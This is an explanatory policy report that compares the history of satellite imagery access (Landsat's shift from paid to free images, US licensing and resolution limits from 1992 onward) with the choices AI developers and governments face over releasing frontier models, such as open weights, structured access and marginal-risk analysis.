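# What satellite imagery policy teaches about access to powerful AI models

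## Satellite images, AI models and the ways of limiting access

Satellite imagery policy is the set of laws, licences, prices and contracts that governments use to control who can get satellite images of the Earth, how sharp those images can be, and how soon after capture they are available. Civilian policy dates from 1972, when the United States launched the first Landsat satellite. AI developers and the governments that oversee them now face a similar choice about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A developer can publish such a model for anyone to copy, sell access to it over the internet, limit it to customers it has checked, or keep it in-house. Governments have tried most of the corresponding restrictions on images, some more than once, and the results are documented.

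### What a satellite image shows

A sensor in orbit records how much light each patch of ground reflects, in one or more bands of wavelengths, and each patch becomes one pixel of an Earth-observation image. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night. How useful an image is and how much harm it could do depend mostly on its resolution, how often a satellite images the same place, the delay before a user gets the picture, and the area it covers.

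Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image. A Landsat pixel is 30 m on a side, which NASA's *Picturing a Pixel* shows is slightly larger than a baseball diamond. At that scale, an image shows the spread of a city but not individual houses, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide fills less than a hundredth of a Landsat pixel, about a twelfth of a pixel at the 10 m resolution of Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, and most of a pixel at the 3 m that Planet, an American company, gives for its small "Dove" satellites. At 0.3 m, the same car covers about 90 pixels, and an analyst can begin to identify what sort of car it is.

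| Satellites | Resolution | Width of ground in view | How often | A 40 m airliner, nose to tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat | 30 m | 185 km | every 16 days per satellite | 1 to 2 pixels |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 290 km | every 5 days for a pair | 4 pixels |
| Planet's Doves | 3 to 4 m | 24 to 33 km per frame | almost daily | 11 to 13 pixels |
| WorldView-3 and WorldView Legion | 0.3 m | 10 km (Legion) | just over a day at best (WorldView-3) | about 130 pixels |

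The bottom row comes from Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar. WorldView-3 was the sharpest commercial satellite when it launched in August 2014. The Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* gives its resolution as 0.31 m, but that applies only to black-and-white images; in colour, a pixel measures 1.24 m. WorldView-3 is no longer the sharpest. Geoimage (2026), an Australian reseller, offers 0.25 m images from a satellite called SpaceEye-T. The OECD reports that a commercial sensor with 10 cm resolution reached orbit in March 2025, though European Space Imaging's *Beginner’s Guide to Satellite Imagery* (2026) still gives 25 to 50 cm as the finest native resolution (before software adds pixels) on sale.

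The danger of satellite images depends on how often they are taken as well as on their resolution. *SSL4EO-L* (2023), a paper on training AI with Landsat images, says in its ethics statement that 30 m images cannot serve surveillance or military purposes at all. This is slightly overstated, since a 2.5 km runway is more than 80 Landsat pixels long. It also overlooks what repeated images can show. The examples in *Commercial Space Remote Sensing and Its Role in National Security*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, are mostly about change over time. A few more missile-loading vehicles at one base mean little in a single image, but small changes across many bases, compared week after week, may give early warning of an attack. Frequent low-resolution radar images of rail yards in the American Midwest could help a trader predict soybean prices.

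Sharpness, area and frequency trade off against one another. A square kilometre takes about 1,100 pixels at 30 m resolution and about 11 million at 0.3 m, and the sharpest satellites image only a narrow strip. According to Air University, the US Air Force's academic arm, WorldView-3 cost nearly $600 million and took a little more than a day to return to a given spot. Planet instead launched 88 Dove satellites in February 2017 and 48 more that July, each about the size of a loaf of bread. This gave it near-daily pictures of all the world's land, at a tenth of WorldView-3's sharpness. Sentinel-2 takes pictures of land everywhere on a fixed schedule, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2015), so nobody has to request one. But someone has to tell a narrow-view satellite where to point. That instruction, called tasking, comes from an identifiable customer, and a supplier or a government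 can refuse it.

Delaying the release of images separates users more cleanly than other limits do. The position of a tank column is very useful within the hour and of little use a month later, while a map of forest loss stays useful for years. Holding an image back for some weeks can therefore remove much of its military use and leave most of its scientific use. The delay also harms the work of reporters and relief workers, who need pictures about as fast as armies do.

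### How developers release a model

A trained AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Forms of release differ mainly in who holds the weights.

With open weights, the developer puts the model's numerical weights online, and anyone may copy, run and alter them. This is less than "open source" in the strict sense, because the training data and code usually stay private. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. Users can also train the model further on their own examples, called fine-tuning, and remove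 its safeguards in the process. The benefits are that outsiders can inspect the model, adapt it to languages the developer neglected, and run it on confidential data without sending that data to anyone. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that open weights alone do not give everyone real access, which also depends on computing resources, technical skill and usefulness for the task. Its comparison of two open-weight and two closed models found similar considerations for both kinds.

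Under the second arrangement, a public service, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. Vetted access limits the service to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, usually for a sensitive capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes restricting all the most capable systems to vetted access, with logs that trace each use to an accountable party and a power to revoke access. A developer may also use a model only internally, and outsiders may then not know it exists.

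Both kinds of service are forms of structured access, a term Shevlane (2022) introduced in *Structured Access*. It means a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, designed to prevent the user from putting the system to harmful use or getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. Shevlane separates use controls from controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls may be built into the software, as when training leaves out a dangerous skill, or applied through procedures, as when the developer turns away applicants who want medical diagnoses from a model unfit to give them. Use controls fail without controls on modification, because a user with the weights can train the missing skill back in.

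The definition rests on a distinction between a model as information and a model as a tool. The files that hold the weights are information, because people can copy them and pass them on, and whoever released them cannot take them back. When the same weights run on a server, they are a tool that the developer can lend. Shevlane argues that partial disclosure of information never works well for dual-use technology, which can be used for good or harm, because people who know enough to get the benefit also know enough to do the harm. Microsoft researchers had this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They were worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model fully, and the rest could not use it at all.

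Critics commonly object that structured access gives power to a few companies. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. The first point depends on governments or independent bodies actually setting the rules, so it is a weak defence of companies deciding alone.

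*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) offered an earlier way of sorting releases, replacing the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's site, reachable through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open with data and code included. Staged release, unlike the other five, is a schedule for widening access. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, putting out four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while the company and outside partners studied possible harms.

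### Marginal risk

Whether a restriction does good depends on what people could do without the restricted thing. Marginal risk is the risk of harm with a release minus the risk in some baseline world without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a six-step test. The analyst (1) names the threat and the attacker, (2) estimates the existing risk, (3) lists the existing defences, (4) presents evidence that the release adds risk given both, (5) estimates how easily new defences could absorb the added risk, and (6) states the assumptions and uncertainty. For instance, a model that repeats facts about pathogens found on Wikipedia would show little added risk at the fourth step.

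They examined seven earlier misuse studies and found that six left out part of this analysis. In their own two worked cases, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for faked sexual images of real people, where a fine-tuned model let amateurs do what had previously required skill. The first judgment has not held up well. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on export controls and national AI capability, reports that by July 2025 a Google agent had found a critical flaw in the widely used database SQLite that only attackers had known about. The test itself does not depend on the 2024 judgments.

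Its weak point is the choice of baseline, which can decide the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that some developers measure against human performance, and others against an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or a competitor's. If each company compares its new model with a rival's latest, ten releases in a row can each seem to add little risk while the total rises above what a regulator would have approved in one step.

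Imagery regulators use a similar idea called foreign availability, which is whether buyers can already get an equivalent product from suppliers outside the regulator's reach. Since 2020, American regulators have sorted satellite systems for licensing partly on that basis, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs FAQ’s*. Unlike marginal risk, foreign availability compares products rather than harms. A second supplier of an equally sharp image can still add risk by being cheaper, faster or less careful about its customers.

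### Five controls

Governments and suppliers in both fields restrict access in five ways, often combining several: charging for access, limiting quality, licensing suppliers, checking users, and delaying release.

Price is the bluntest way to limit access because it keeps out people with little money, whatever they intend. The US government charged for Landsat images for decades before making them free, and a fee too high for a graduate student would not stop a foreign army. AI companies charge a subscription or a fee per request, while people who run open-weight models have to pay for the computers. Because of that cost, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

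Limiting quality means releasing a weaker version of the product. American licences long capped the resolution of images that companies could sell, and Japan sets a licensing threshold of two metres for optical sensors. GPT-2's smaller versions worked the same way, and Shevlane objects that they were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. The same objection applies to satellite images, because blurring that hides a tank also hides a tractor. A hosted model allows more selective limits. Google's image-analysis service, for example, recognises the faces of a particular set of celebrities and no one else.

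A supplier's licence puts the duty on the company. According to the OECD, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United States all had explicit rules for Earth-observation data in 2024. An American licence also lets the government order an operator to stop collecting or releasing images of an area for a time, a power called shutter control. Licensing fits AI services less well. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department demanded an export licence before foreigners could use two models made by Anthropic, an American developer. Export law had developed around goods that move from one country to another. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that in this case the weights stayed in the United States and only access to them crossed the border.

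Checking each user or order is the most selective way to limit access, but it also takes the most work. Germany and India have screened orders for satellite images this way. Shevlane compares it to the way laboratories that print DNA on request examine each order for signs of a bioweapon. The method requires the supplier to deal with each user, which doesn't happen with a free download.

Delay can protect against a danger that fades, as with the tank column. A model's abilities do not fade, so delaying its release helps only if others use the time, for example to repair vulnerable software. Delay also requires keeping the image or model secret until its release. In 2022 Stability AI, which makes image generators, first offered its Stable Diffusion model only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, Solaiman notes.

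### Why compare the two

Satellite images and AI models both have civilian and military uses that are hard to separate. Satellites that detect illegal fishing also detect troop movements, and Lawfare, an American legal publication, notes that services used for journalism, aid work, arms-control checks, insurance and farming can also support military operations. Private companies are major suppliers in both fields. Private operators ran 270 of the 472 Earth-observation satellites counted in 2024, and companies build the leading AI models.

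Foreign rivals limit what any one government can achieve by restricting access. In 2021, the US agency that runs spy satellites drafted a contract clause to withhold commercial images of chosen areas, but CSIS pointed out that foreign operators could still sell theirs. Chinese open-weight models limit American AI rules in a similar way. The government restricting access is also a customer with its own interests. The draft clause would have reserved the images for users the government approved. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, a June 2026 executive order provides for a voluntary preview of certain AI models for the US government before any other "trusted partner" gets them.

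We found no published study devoted to this comparison. The nearest is *Sovereign by necessity*, which compares frontier AI with encryption, Cold War export controls and satellite navigation. In its navigation case, the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny it, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Satellite imagery is closer to the present market in models, because it has many competing suppliers and buyers can copy the files, whereas GPS is a single service run by one state. Where we name no source for a parallel between images and models, we have inferred it from two separate literatures. A picture of an airfield is a different kind of thing from a program that can write an attack on the airfield's computers, and we consider how much of the lesson still applies after presenting the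 cases.

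## Landsat: from paid images to free downloads

The US government has sold Landsat images for roughly the cost of copying them, let a company sell them for thousands of dollars each and, since 2008, given them away. The images changed much less than the price did, so their history is a fair test of how price affects the use of satellite data and who stops buying when it rises.

### Cheap images in the 1970s

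NASA launched the first Landsat satellite on 23 July 1972. Three years earlier, William Pecora, then director of the US Geological Survey (USGS), had argued that scientists should get the data freely. But they had to pay small fees from the start, which NASA's *Open Data* attributes largely to the time that processing took. The files were huge for the period, few programs could read them, and most users were academics and government agencies with mainframe computers.

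Under its department's rules, USGS charged only the cost of reproducing an archived item, not the much higher cost of collecting the data. *The Availability of Landsat Data*, by Draeger, Holm and colleagues, reports that photographic images cost between $8 and $50. A computer tape holding one scene, the standard Landsat frame, cost $200. Sales brought in about $3 million a year.

Low prices also served foreign policy. Williamson's *The Landsat Legacy* describes the policy of supplying anyone, whatever their politics, as a Cold War demonstration of openness. The United States helped ten other countries set up receiving stations, and NASA gave universities $8 million to $10 million over ten years for research and training with the images. In 1976 the USGS data centre in South Dakota shipped almost 300,000 photographic frames and about 3,000 tapes. Universities bought more than 25,000 of the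 photographs and 270 of the tapes for $177,000, or about $7 an item.

### NOAA and EOSAT raise the price

In November 1979 President Carter moved Landsat from NASA to NOAA, which already ran the weather satellites. His officials expected the number of customers to grow under NOAA until companies could pay for their own satellites. The White House budget office then ordered NOAA to recover its operating costs from sales, and in October 1981 the price of a tape rose from $200 to $650.

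NOAA had forecast in 1980 that raising prices five- to tenfold would easily cover the cost of handling data on the ground and eventually bring in $30 million to $40 million a year. If sales also grew by 10 per cent a year and foreign receiving stations' fees rose fivefold, it expected $140 million a year by 2000. Revenue was about $3 million in 1980, so even a tenfold price rise would bring in $30 million only if customers kept buying as much data as before.

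The Reagan administration wanted a private owner for Landsat as soon as possible, and at first it wanted to sell the weather satellites too. Foreign governments that had exchanged weather data freely with the United States warned that they would start charging for it, and Congress forbade that sale. Landsat had fewer defenders, and some of its supporters backed a transfer to industry because they feared the administration would otherwise cancel the programme.

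Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Commercialization Act in July 1984, and EOSAT, a new company formed by RCA and Hughes Aircraft, won the contract. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Landsat*, the government promised EOSAT $250 million towards two new satellites, plus the cost of launching them and of running the two already in orbit. The administration then declined to pay what it had promised. After years of dispute, the two sides settled on a single satellite, Landsat 6, which failed to reach orbit in 1993.

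By then Landsat had a better instrument, the Thematic Mapper, with pixels 30 m wide, compared with 80 m for the original scanner. NOAA charged $2,800 for a tape of 30 m data in 1982 and $4,400 in 1985. EOSAT cut the price to $3,300 when it took over, but by 1997 it was charging $4,400 again.

*Opening the archive* (Wulder, Masek and colleagues, 2012) puts the peak price at $4,400, while NASA puts it at "up to $6,000". The difference is probably a $1,600 acquisition fee, which Draeger and colleagues list separately from the $4,400 NOAA charged for a tape in 1985.

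| Year | Distributor | List price of a digital scene | Digital items distributed | Photographs distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | USGS | $200 (80 m) | 2,982 | 134,482 |
| 1982 | NOAA | $650 (80 m), $2,800 (30 m) | 4,974 | 115,025 |
| 1985 | NOAA, then EOSAT | $4,400, then $3,300 (30 m) | 6,704 | 39,079 |
| 1989 | EOSAT | $660 (80 m), $3,600 (30 m) | 9,103 | 3,623 |
| 2001 | USGS | $600 (Landsat 7) | 19,000 to 25,000 | not reported |
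| 2009 | USGS | free | 1.4 million (13 months from December 2008) | not reported |
| 2010 | USGS | free | 2.8 million | not reported |

The figures up to 1989 come from Draeger and colleagues and leave out some items that EOSAT shipped from its own office. The figures for 2009 and 2010 come from Wulder and colleagues, whose text gives a lower figure of 2.5 million for 2010.

### Why cost recovery failed

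Higher prices brought in more money. Reported US revenue from Landsat data rose from $2.2 million in 1979 to $14.6 million in 1991. But that was less than half of NOAA's lower forecast, and the worldwide total, including sales by foreign receiving stations, never passed $24.1 million. By 1995 US revenue had fallen to $6.7 million. Williamson puts the cost of operating the system at $25 million to $40 million a year, of which sales could recover about $10 million. Sales never came near paying for new satellites. In 1992 the government expected to spend $880 million on building, launching and running Landsat 7 for five years.

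Sales of Landsat photographs slumped each time the price rose, and almost disappeared. Tape sales roughly tripled between 1979 and 1989, while the average price of a tape rose from $200 to $1,000. Histories of the programme often say that sales fell with every price rise, which is true of photographs but not of tapes. Customers were moving from prints to computers anyway, and Draeger and colleagues could not tell how much of the shift was due to price.

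The price most clearly affected who bought the images. In 1988 universities paid $330,000 for about 400 photographs and 380 tapes. That was nearly twice what they spent in 1976, for about 3 per cent as many items. Their share of all tapes fell from about 9 per cent to about 4 per cent. By the late 1980s the main buyers were a few government agencies and some aggressive companies. Schools, state and local governments, and poorer countries were buying much less.

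When the heads of national remote-sensing centres met in Shanghai in July 1988, those from Indonesia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka all complained about money. The sale terms made matters worse, because a country that had spent scarce foreign currency on a tape could not freely share copies among its own institutions.

The market stayed small for several reasons. The federal government was the largest customer, but no single agency needed the images enough to pay for the system. NOAA had no use for images of land, so nobody there fought for the next satellite. The 1984 Act also required EOSAT to sell raw data to everyone on the same terms, which left it little freedom to charge an oil firm more than a geography department, as a company with high fixed costs normally would. EOSAT eventually offered academics a small set of scenes at a nominal fee.

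Customers also had reason to doubt that the service would last. The government nearly shut Landsat down several times because it was short a few million dollars, and few people will buy equipment and train staff to use data that may stop next year.

EOSAT blamed some of its losses on subsidised foreign rivals, chiefly the French SPOT satellite, which began supplying 10 m images in 1986. Williamson disagrees, arguing that SPOT's energetic salesmanship enlarged the market and that both companies sold more. The revenue figures support his account, at least up to 1991.

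Wulder and colleagues report that a changed collection plan under EOSAT left less data available. This loss was permanent, because lowering the price later could not supply images that had never been taken, such as one of a forest as it stood in 1987.

### Back to the cost of a copy

In 1990 John Knauss, the NOAA official responsible, told the Senate that commercialising Landsat as first planned was "not possible". There were other reasons to change the plan. American planners had used Landsat and SPOT images to map the Persian Gulf for the war against Iraq, and could show the maps openly to their allies. Climate researchers had begun to value Landsat's record, by then twenty years long. Officials also worried about leaving the world market to SPOT.

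The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 returned Landsat to the government. Congress found that high prices had held back scientific use, and it capped the price of Landsat 7 data at the cost of filling an order. The price could no longer include any share of the cost of the satellite. (Another part of the Act set terms for licensing private imaging satellites.)

EOSAT kept its rights to the satellites already flying, so for some years the same image had two prices. Under an agreement reached in 1994, federal agencies, their contractors and certain affiliated researchers could buy an archived 30 m scene from USGS for $425. Everyone else had to buy scenes less than ten years old from EOSAT, which charged $4,400 each in 1997. Buyers at the lower price signed a form certifying their status and could use the newer data only for non-commercial purposes. These checks on users were there to protect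 EOSAT's sales and had nothing to do with security.

Landsat 7 launched in April 1999, and USGS charged $600 a scene. Buyers could now share the images, and China, Canada and Australia began to use Landsat for national maps of forest and land cover.

Sales peaked in 2001, at 19,000 scenes according to NASA's *Fifteen Years of Open Data Allows Advancements in Landsat Use and Research* (2023) or about 25,000 according to Wulder and colleagues. NASA's figure covers only Landsat 7 scenes sold in the fiscal year, while the higher one seems to cover all Landsat images, which would explain the difference. At $600 each, even 25,000 scenes would have brought in only $15 million.

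### Free downloads from 2008

In January 2008 Barbara Ryan of USGS and Michael Freilich of NASA signed a policy that made the images free. Ryan had pressed for it for years. Cheap storage and the internet had also made it easier by reducing the cost of filling an order, to which the 1992 Act tied the price. New Landsat 7 images became free in July 2008, and by February 2009 anyone could download the entire archive.

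Before October 2008, USGS had never sold more than 3,000 scenes in a month. Users downloaded an average of 108,000 a month over the 13 months from December 2008, and about 258,000 a month in the first half of 2011. By then people in more than 180 countries had used the service. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat 9 and the Future of the Sustainable Land Imaging Program*, the 100 millionth download came on 11 March 2020. That year USGS began releasing the data through a commercial cloud service, where users can process images without downloading them. According to slides published by the National Academies, the cloud copy was on track for more than 14 billion accesses in a year. That figure isn't comparable to the download counts, because an access may be a request for a small piece of one image.

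When each Landsat scene cost hundreds of dollars, a research team could map change over a large area at long intervals or over a small area at short ones. Once images were free, a team could take every image of a place, discard the cloudy pixels and track the ground year by year. Wulder and colleagues list studies that used such series to date insect attacks on forests, follow regrowth after fires and measure the spread of paved ground in cities. Several of these studies appeared between 1998 and 2007, when images still cost money, so the method existed before free data made it affordable on a large scale.

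Publications rose as well. A USGS chart that NASA reproduces shows Landsat citations and the price per scene from 1970 to 2022, with citations climbing steeply once the price reaches zero. But satellite research in general was growing over those years, and without a comparison group, the chart cannot separate that growth from the effect of the price.

USGS has also estimated the images' benefits in dollars. Its estimate for 2011 was $2.19 billion, of which users in the United States received $1.79 billion, according to the Spanish news site OKDiario. Its estimate for 2017 was $3.45 billion. Both estimates use contingent valuation, a survey method in which economists ask users whether they would pay a stated price for something they now get free. The economists use the answers to estimate what an average scene is worth to a user, then multiply by the number of scenes downloaded.

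These figures measure benefit to users and are a poor guide to what the government could collect. Nobody in the survey had to pay, and the multiplication uses the number people take when scenes are free. When scenes cost $600, people bought about 25,000 in the best year.

### How much of the growth came from the price?

The internet and cheaper computers spread over the same years and must explain some of the growth. Williamson already thought in 1997 that personal computers, mapping software, CD-ROMs and the internet had done more for the market in satellite data than any Landsat policy.

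Monthly volume rose about 36-fold in little more than a year, from a record of 3,000 scenes to an average of 108,000. Computers and internet connections improved far less than that between 2008 and 2009, so most of the jump must have come from the new policy, which removed both the fee and the work of ordering and paying.

The price stayed at zero, so the later growth in downloads probably came from new satellites, images that arrived ready for analysis and cheaper computing. Users had downloaded about 6 million scenes by September 2011 and 100 million by March 2020. That is an average of roughly 900,000 a month between those dates, more than eight times the first-year rate, assuming that USGS counted downloads the same way throughout.

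Wulder and colleagues hold technology roughly constant by comparing NASA's MODIS instrument with Europe's MERIS, which produced similar data in the same period. MODIS data were free and easy to get online, MERIS data were harder to obtain, and researchers used MODIS much more. However, cheap data did little for digital work until computers were cheap too. In the 1970s, data tapes cost only $200, but few customers had a computer that could read one, and USGS shipped about 3,000 a year.

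Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. The old sales figures understate use because, after 1999, a whole department could share one paid scene. Once scenes were free, people could download them and never use them, so the new figures overstate it. The number of copies rose 112-fold, from 25,000 scenes in 2001 to 2.8 million in 2010, but the amount of useful work surely rose less.

### The attempt to bring back fees

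In 2017 the leaders of the Interior Department, which oversees USGS, asked the agency to consider charging for Landsat data again. USGS passed the question to the Landsat Advisory Group, part of a federal advisory committee on mapping. In August 2018 USGS widened the question to cover several ways of sharing costs, including different fees for different kinds of customers.

In 2019 the group advised against any fee for data like those from Landsat 8 and Landsat 9. According to USGS's summary of the findings, a fee would raise little net revenue, perhaps less than the cost of collecting it. It would hurt American companies that sell satellite images or build products from them, and it would require changes to law and regulations. The group also considered charging only for sharper images or special requests, but found enough risks to recommend further study first.

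The harm to image companies makes sense because free Landsat images help to sell commercial ones, even though they may look like unfair competition. Williamson explained the connection in 1997. A customer can use cheap, wide Landsat images for the groundwork and then buy sharp commercial images only where they are needed.

The finding on revenue fits the earlier record. When scenes cost $600 each, sales never brought in more than $15 million a year, while USGS requested $82 million for satellite operations alone in the 2026 budget. The advisers thought the government would save more by finding cheaper ways to build and launch the satellites.

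### Buying images from companies, 2025 and 2026

The debate then shifted from the price of the images to the cost of the satellites. NASA and USGS had designed Landsat Next, a trio of satellites for launch around 2030. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat Next on the Horizon* (2024), the trio would have collected about 15 times as much data as Landsat 9. A National Academies committee noted that this went well beyond continuing the existing record.

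In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress for no Landsat Next funding in fiscal 2026. It requested $70 million for land imaging in general, some of it to study cheaper designs that might make more use of commercial suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat, What's Next?* (2025). It also proposed cutting USGS satellite operations by $14 million.

That October, NASA's *Landsat Next Mission Alternatives Assessment Team (MAAT) Co-Chair's Report* (2025) assessed ten alternative designs and found that four fitted the proposed budget at low risk. Only two of these also met the requirements for performance and for a launch in 2031. Both would launch a single set of the new instruments. One would also keep a second set in storage, while the other would spend more on developing commercial suppliers. Buying everything from companies carried too much risk. No combination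 of suppliers could meet all the Landsat requirements, partly because their satellites could not calibrate themselves. Different satellites would also record different wavelengths at different times, and nobody yet knew how hard it would be to merge the results.

Congress did not accept the cuts in full. The spending act for NASA and the Interior Department became law on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* describes the totals for NASA and NOAA as much closer to the previous year's than to the administration's request. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) lists the Landsat Next design among the items the final law protected.

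Even so, the mission has shrunk. USGS's *Landsat 10* lists a new name for the next satellite and an expected launch in 2031, and NASA describes one set of instruments designed to last five years. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, quoted by OKDiario, NASA calls for "one final government satellite" and then a gradual move to a commercial solution.

On 31 August 2026, the agencies presented industry with their plan for that move. NASA and USGS's *Sustainable Land Imaging (SLI) Commercial Transition* (2026) sets a goal of making all or most Landsat products from commercial data by 2035. Demonstrations would run through fiscal 2027 and 2028, and some products would go into regular service between 2029 and 2031. In 2031 the agencies would assess whether the technology and the market were good enough, and full operation would follow from 2032. The first candidates are maps of shallow seabeds, surface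 water, burned land and burn severity.

The government would keep giving away the basic measurements, the standard products showing ground reflectance and temperature, and "select" products derived from them. The word "select" means that some derived products could carry a fee or a restrictive licence. The plan lists licensing and a business model that can pay for free access as problems still to solve. Similar problems arose in the EOSAT years, when the operator's copyright stopped buyers from sharing what they had bought. A private supplier may also stop releasing images, as some did with images of the Middle East in 2026.

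So far the agencies have promised companies very little. NASA's *Sustainable Land Imaging (SLI) Commercial Transition Initiative* invites comments but states that it does not commit the government to buy anything. In *EarthDaily Secures $3 Million NASA Task Order to Advance Landsat Integration*, Faleti (2026) reported one early step, an order to test a company's images against Landsat standards.

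### What this suggests about the price of AI

A high price excludes people with little money, whatever their intentions. When Landsat images cost thousands of dollars, universities and poorer countries cut back while government agencies and large companies kept buying. If an AI developer charged a high price for a model that could help someone attack computer networks, the price would keep out students and small charities more reliably than it would keep out a criminal group expecting to make millions.

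Price is also a weaker barrier for AI than it was for Landsat, because high prices do not last. EOSAT could hold its price for more than ten years because nobody else had the Landsat archive. An AI developer can keep the price of its own model high, but it cannot stop competitors from offering the same ability more cheaply a year later. The research group Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and less than $5 in three. The cost of answering PhD-level science questions at 75 per cent accuracy fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later.

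A high price therefore mainly delays access to a dangerous ability, and it doesn't delay those with the most money. Large open-weight models are expensive to run, which limits misuse, but this protection also weakens as costs fall. If only well-funded groups can afford to misuse such a model this year, many more people will be able to afford the same ability within two or three years.

Landsat's success as a free service is weaker evidence for releasing AI models openly, because its images carried little security risk by the time they became free. In the mid-1970s engineers studied a sharper 15 m band for Landsat, but the government dropped it because of national security restrictions. By the early 1990s a Russian firm was selling 2 m images, and Landsat 6 was designed with a 15 m band. Landsat 7 also carried one, and its data were among those the public got for free in 2008. The images still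 had some military value, as the Gulf War maps showed. The new commercial products may be a harder test, since the agencies want seabed and burn maps with pixels of 1 to 5 m, and USGS lists military logistics and tactics among the uses of its water maps.

The Landsat example also doesn't show who would pay for a free model. Taxpayers had already bought the satellites, and each additional download cost almost nothing, so there was little reason to charge for it. Downloading a model's weights costs just as little, but a hosted model uses computing power every time it answers. A private company that gives its weights away also still has to fund the training of its next model through other sales, investors, or a government subsidy, as EOSAT tried to do.

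## US licences and resolution limits, 1992 to 2014

The 1992 law that returned Landsat to the government also set the terms for American companies to fly their own imaging satellites. Each company needed a licence from the Commerce Department, and the government used these licences to limit how sharp the images were that companies could sell to ordinary customers. Officials relaxed the main limit from 3 m in 1993 to 0.25 m in 2014. Each change followed a company's request, and the last one took 13 months.

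### Foreign images and the first licences

Congress had offered almost the same licensing terms in 1984, but Williamson notes that no company took them up before 1992. By then foreign suppliers had changed the market. The French SPOT satellite, in orbit since 1986, could point its cameras sideways and photograph a place again within days, instead of waiting 26 days to pass overhead. In 1992 the Russian firm Soyuzkarta began selling images from a formerly secret camera called the KVR-1000, and a picture of the Pentagon at 2 m resolution attracted attention in Washington. The camera's film had to return to Earth, so its pictures arrived too late to follow moving troops. But the sales showed that other countries would sell sharp images whatever the United States did.

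A small company called WorldView applied for a licence in October 1992, just after the Act became law. It wanted to sell images with 3 m resolution from a small, cheap satellite based partly on missile-defence research. The Commerce Department granted the licence in January 1993, in the last days of the first Bush administration. In June Lockheed asked to sell 1 m images, and Orbital Sciences soon made a similar request. Some officials thought 1 m resolution was too close to what spy planes and classified satellites could do, and the new Clinton administration decided to write a general policy before answering.

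President Clinton signed that policy, Presidential Decision Directive 23, on 9 March 1994. The declassified file, *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (White House, 1994), includes a memo to the president from Samuel Berger, then deputy national security adviser. Berger wrote that the government had not previously encouraged private companies to sell high-quality images, and he gave several reasons to change course. Russia, France, China and Japan already had space industries, and Israel, India and others were building theirs. Fewer intelligence methods were still secret, and licence applications had piled up while officials argued.

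In public, the administration talked mostly about business. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1994) valued the world market at nearly $400 million and projected that it would pass $2 billion by 2000. Berger's memo to the president put the figure at $5 billion to $15 billion. The public statement reached $15 billion only by including digital maps and the data that go with them.

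Under the directive, officials would look favourably on a satellite if its abilities were already sold abroad or a foreign supplier planned to offer them. The directive also told the State Department to prepare talks with other supplier countries about shared limits. Canada later regulated its own satellites with American encouragement, according to the RAND research institute's study *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Industry* (O'Connell, Baker and colleagues, 2001).

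### How a company got a licence

The *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992* requires anyone under American jurisdiction who operates a private imaging satellite to have a licence. The Commerce Department issues licences through NOAA, but the Secretary of Defense decides which conditions are needed for national security, and the Secretary of State decides which are needed to meet international obligations. The Act left it unclear whether Commerce could license a satellite over their objections. Berger admitted in his memo that the agencies disagreed on this and that the directive would not settle it. State and then Defense held up the directive for several days. Its final text let cabinet members ask the president to settle disputes over interrupting a satellite's service.

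NOAA published a full licensing procedure in *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2000). The applicant described its satellites, orbits, cameras, ground stations, and foreign owners and lenders. NOAA then had three working days to send copies to the Defense, State and Interior departments and the intelligence agencies. These agencies had ten working days to ask for missing information, which paused the review period, and 30 days from receiving a complete application to recommend approval or refusal. If Defense or State wanted conditions that Commerce opposed, officials met to seek a compromise. If they failed, the secretary or deputy secretary of the department seeking the conditions had to put the demand in writing, and Commerce could appeal to the national security adviser and finally to the president.

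The Act allows 120 days for the whole review. If Commerce misses the deadline, the applicant still has no licence, and Commerce only has to tell the applicant which issues remain and how to resolve them.

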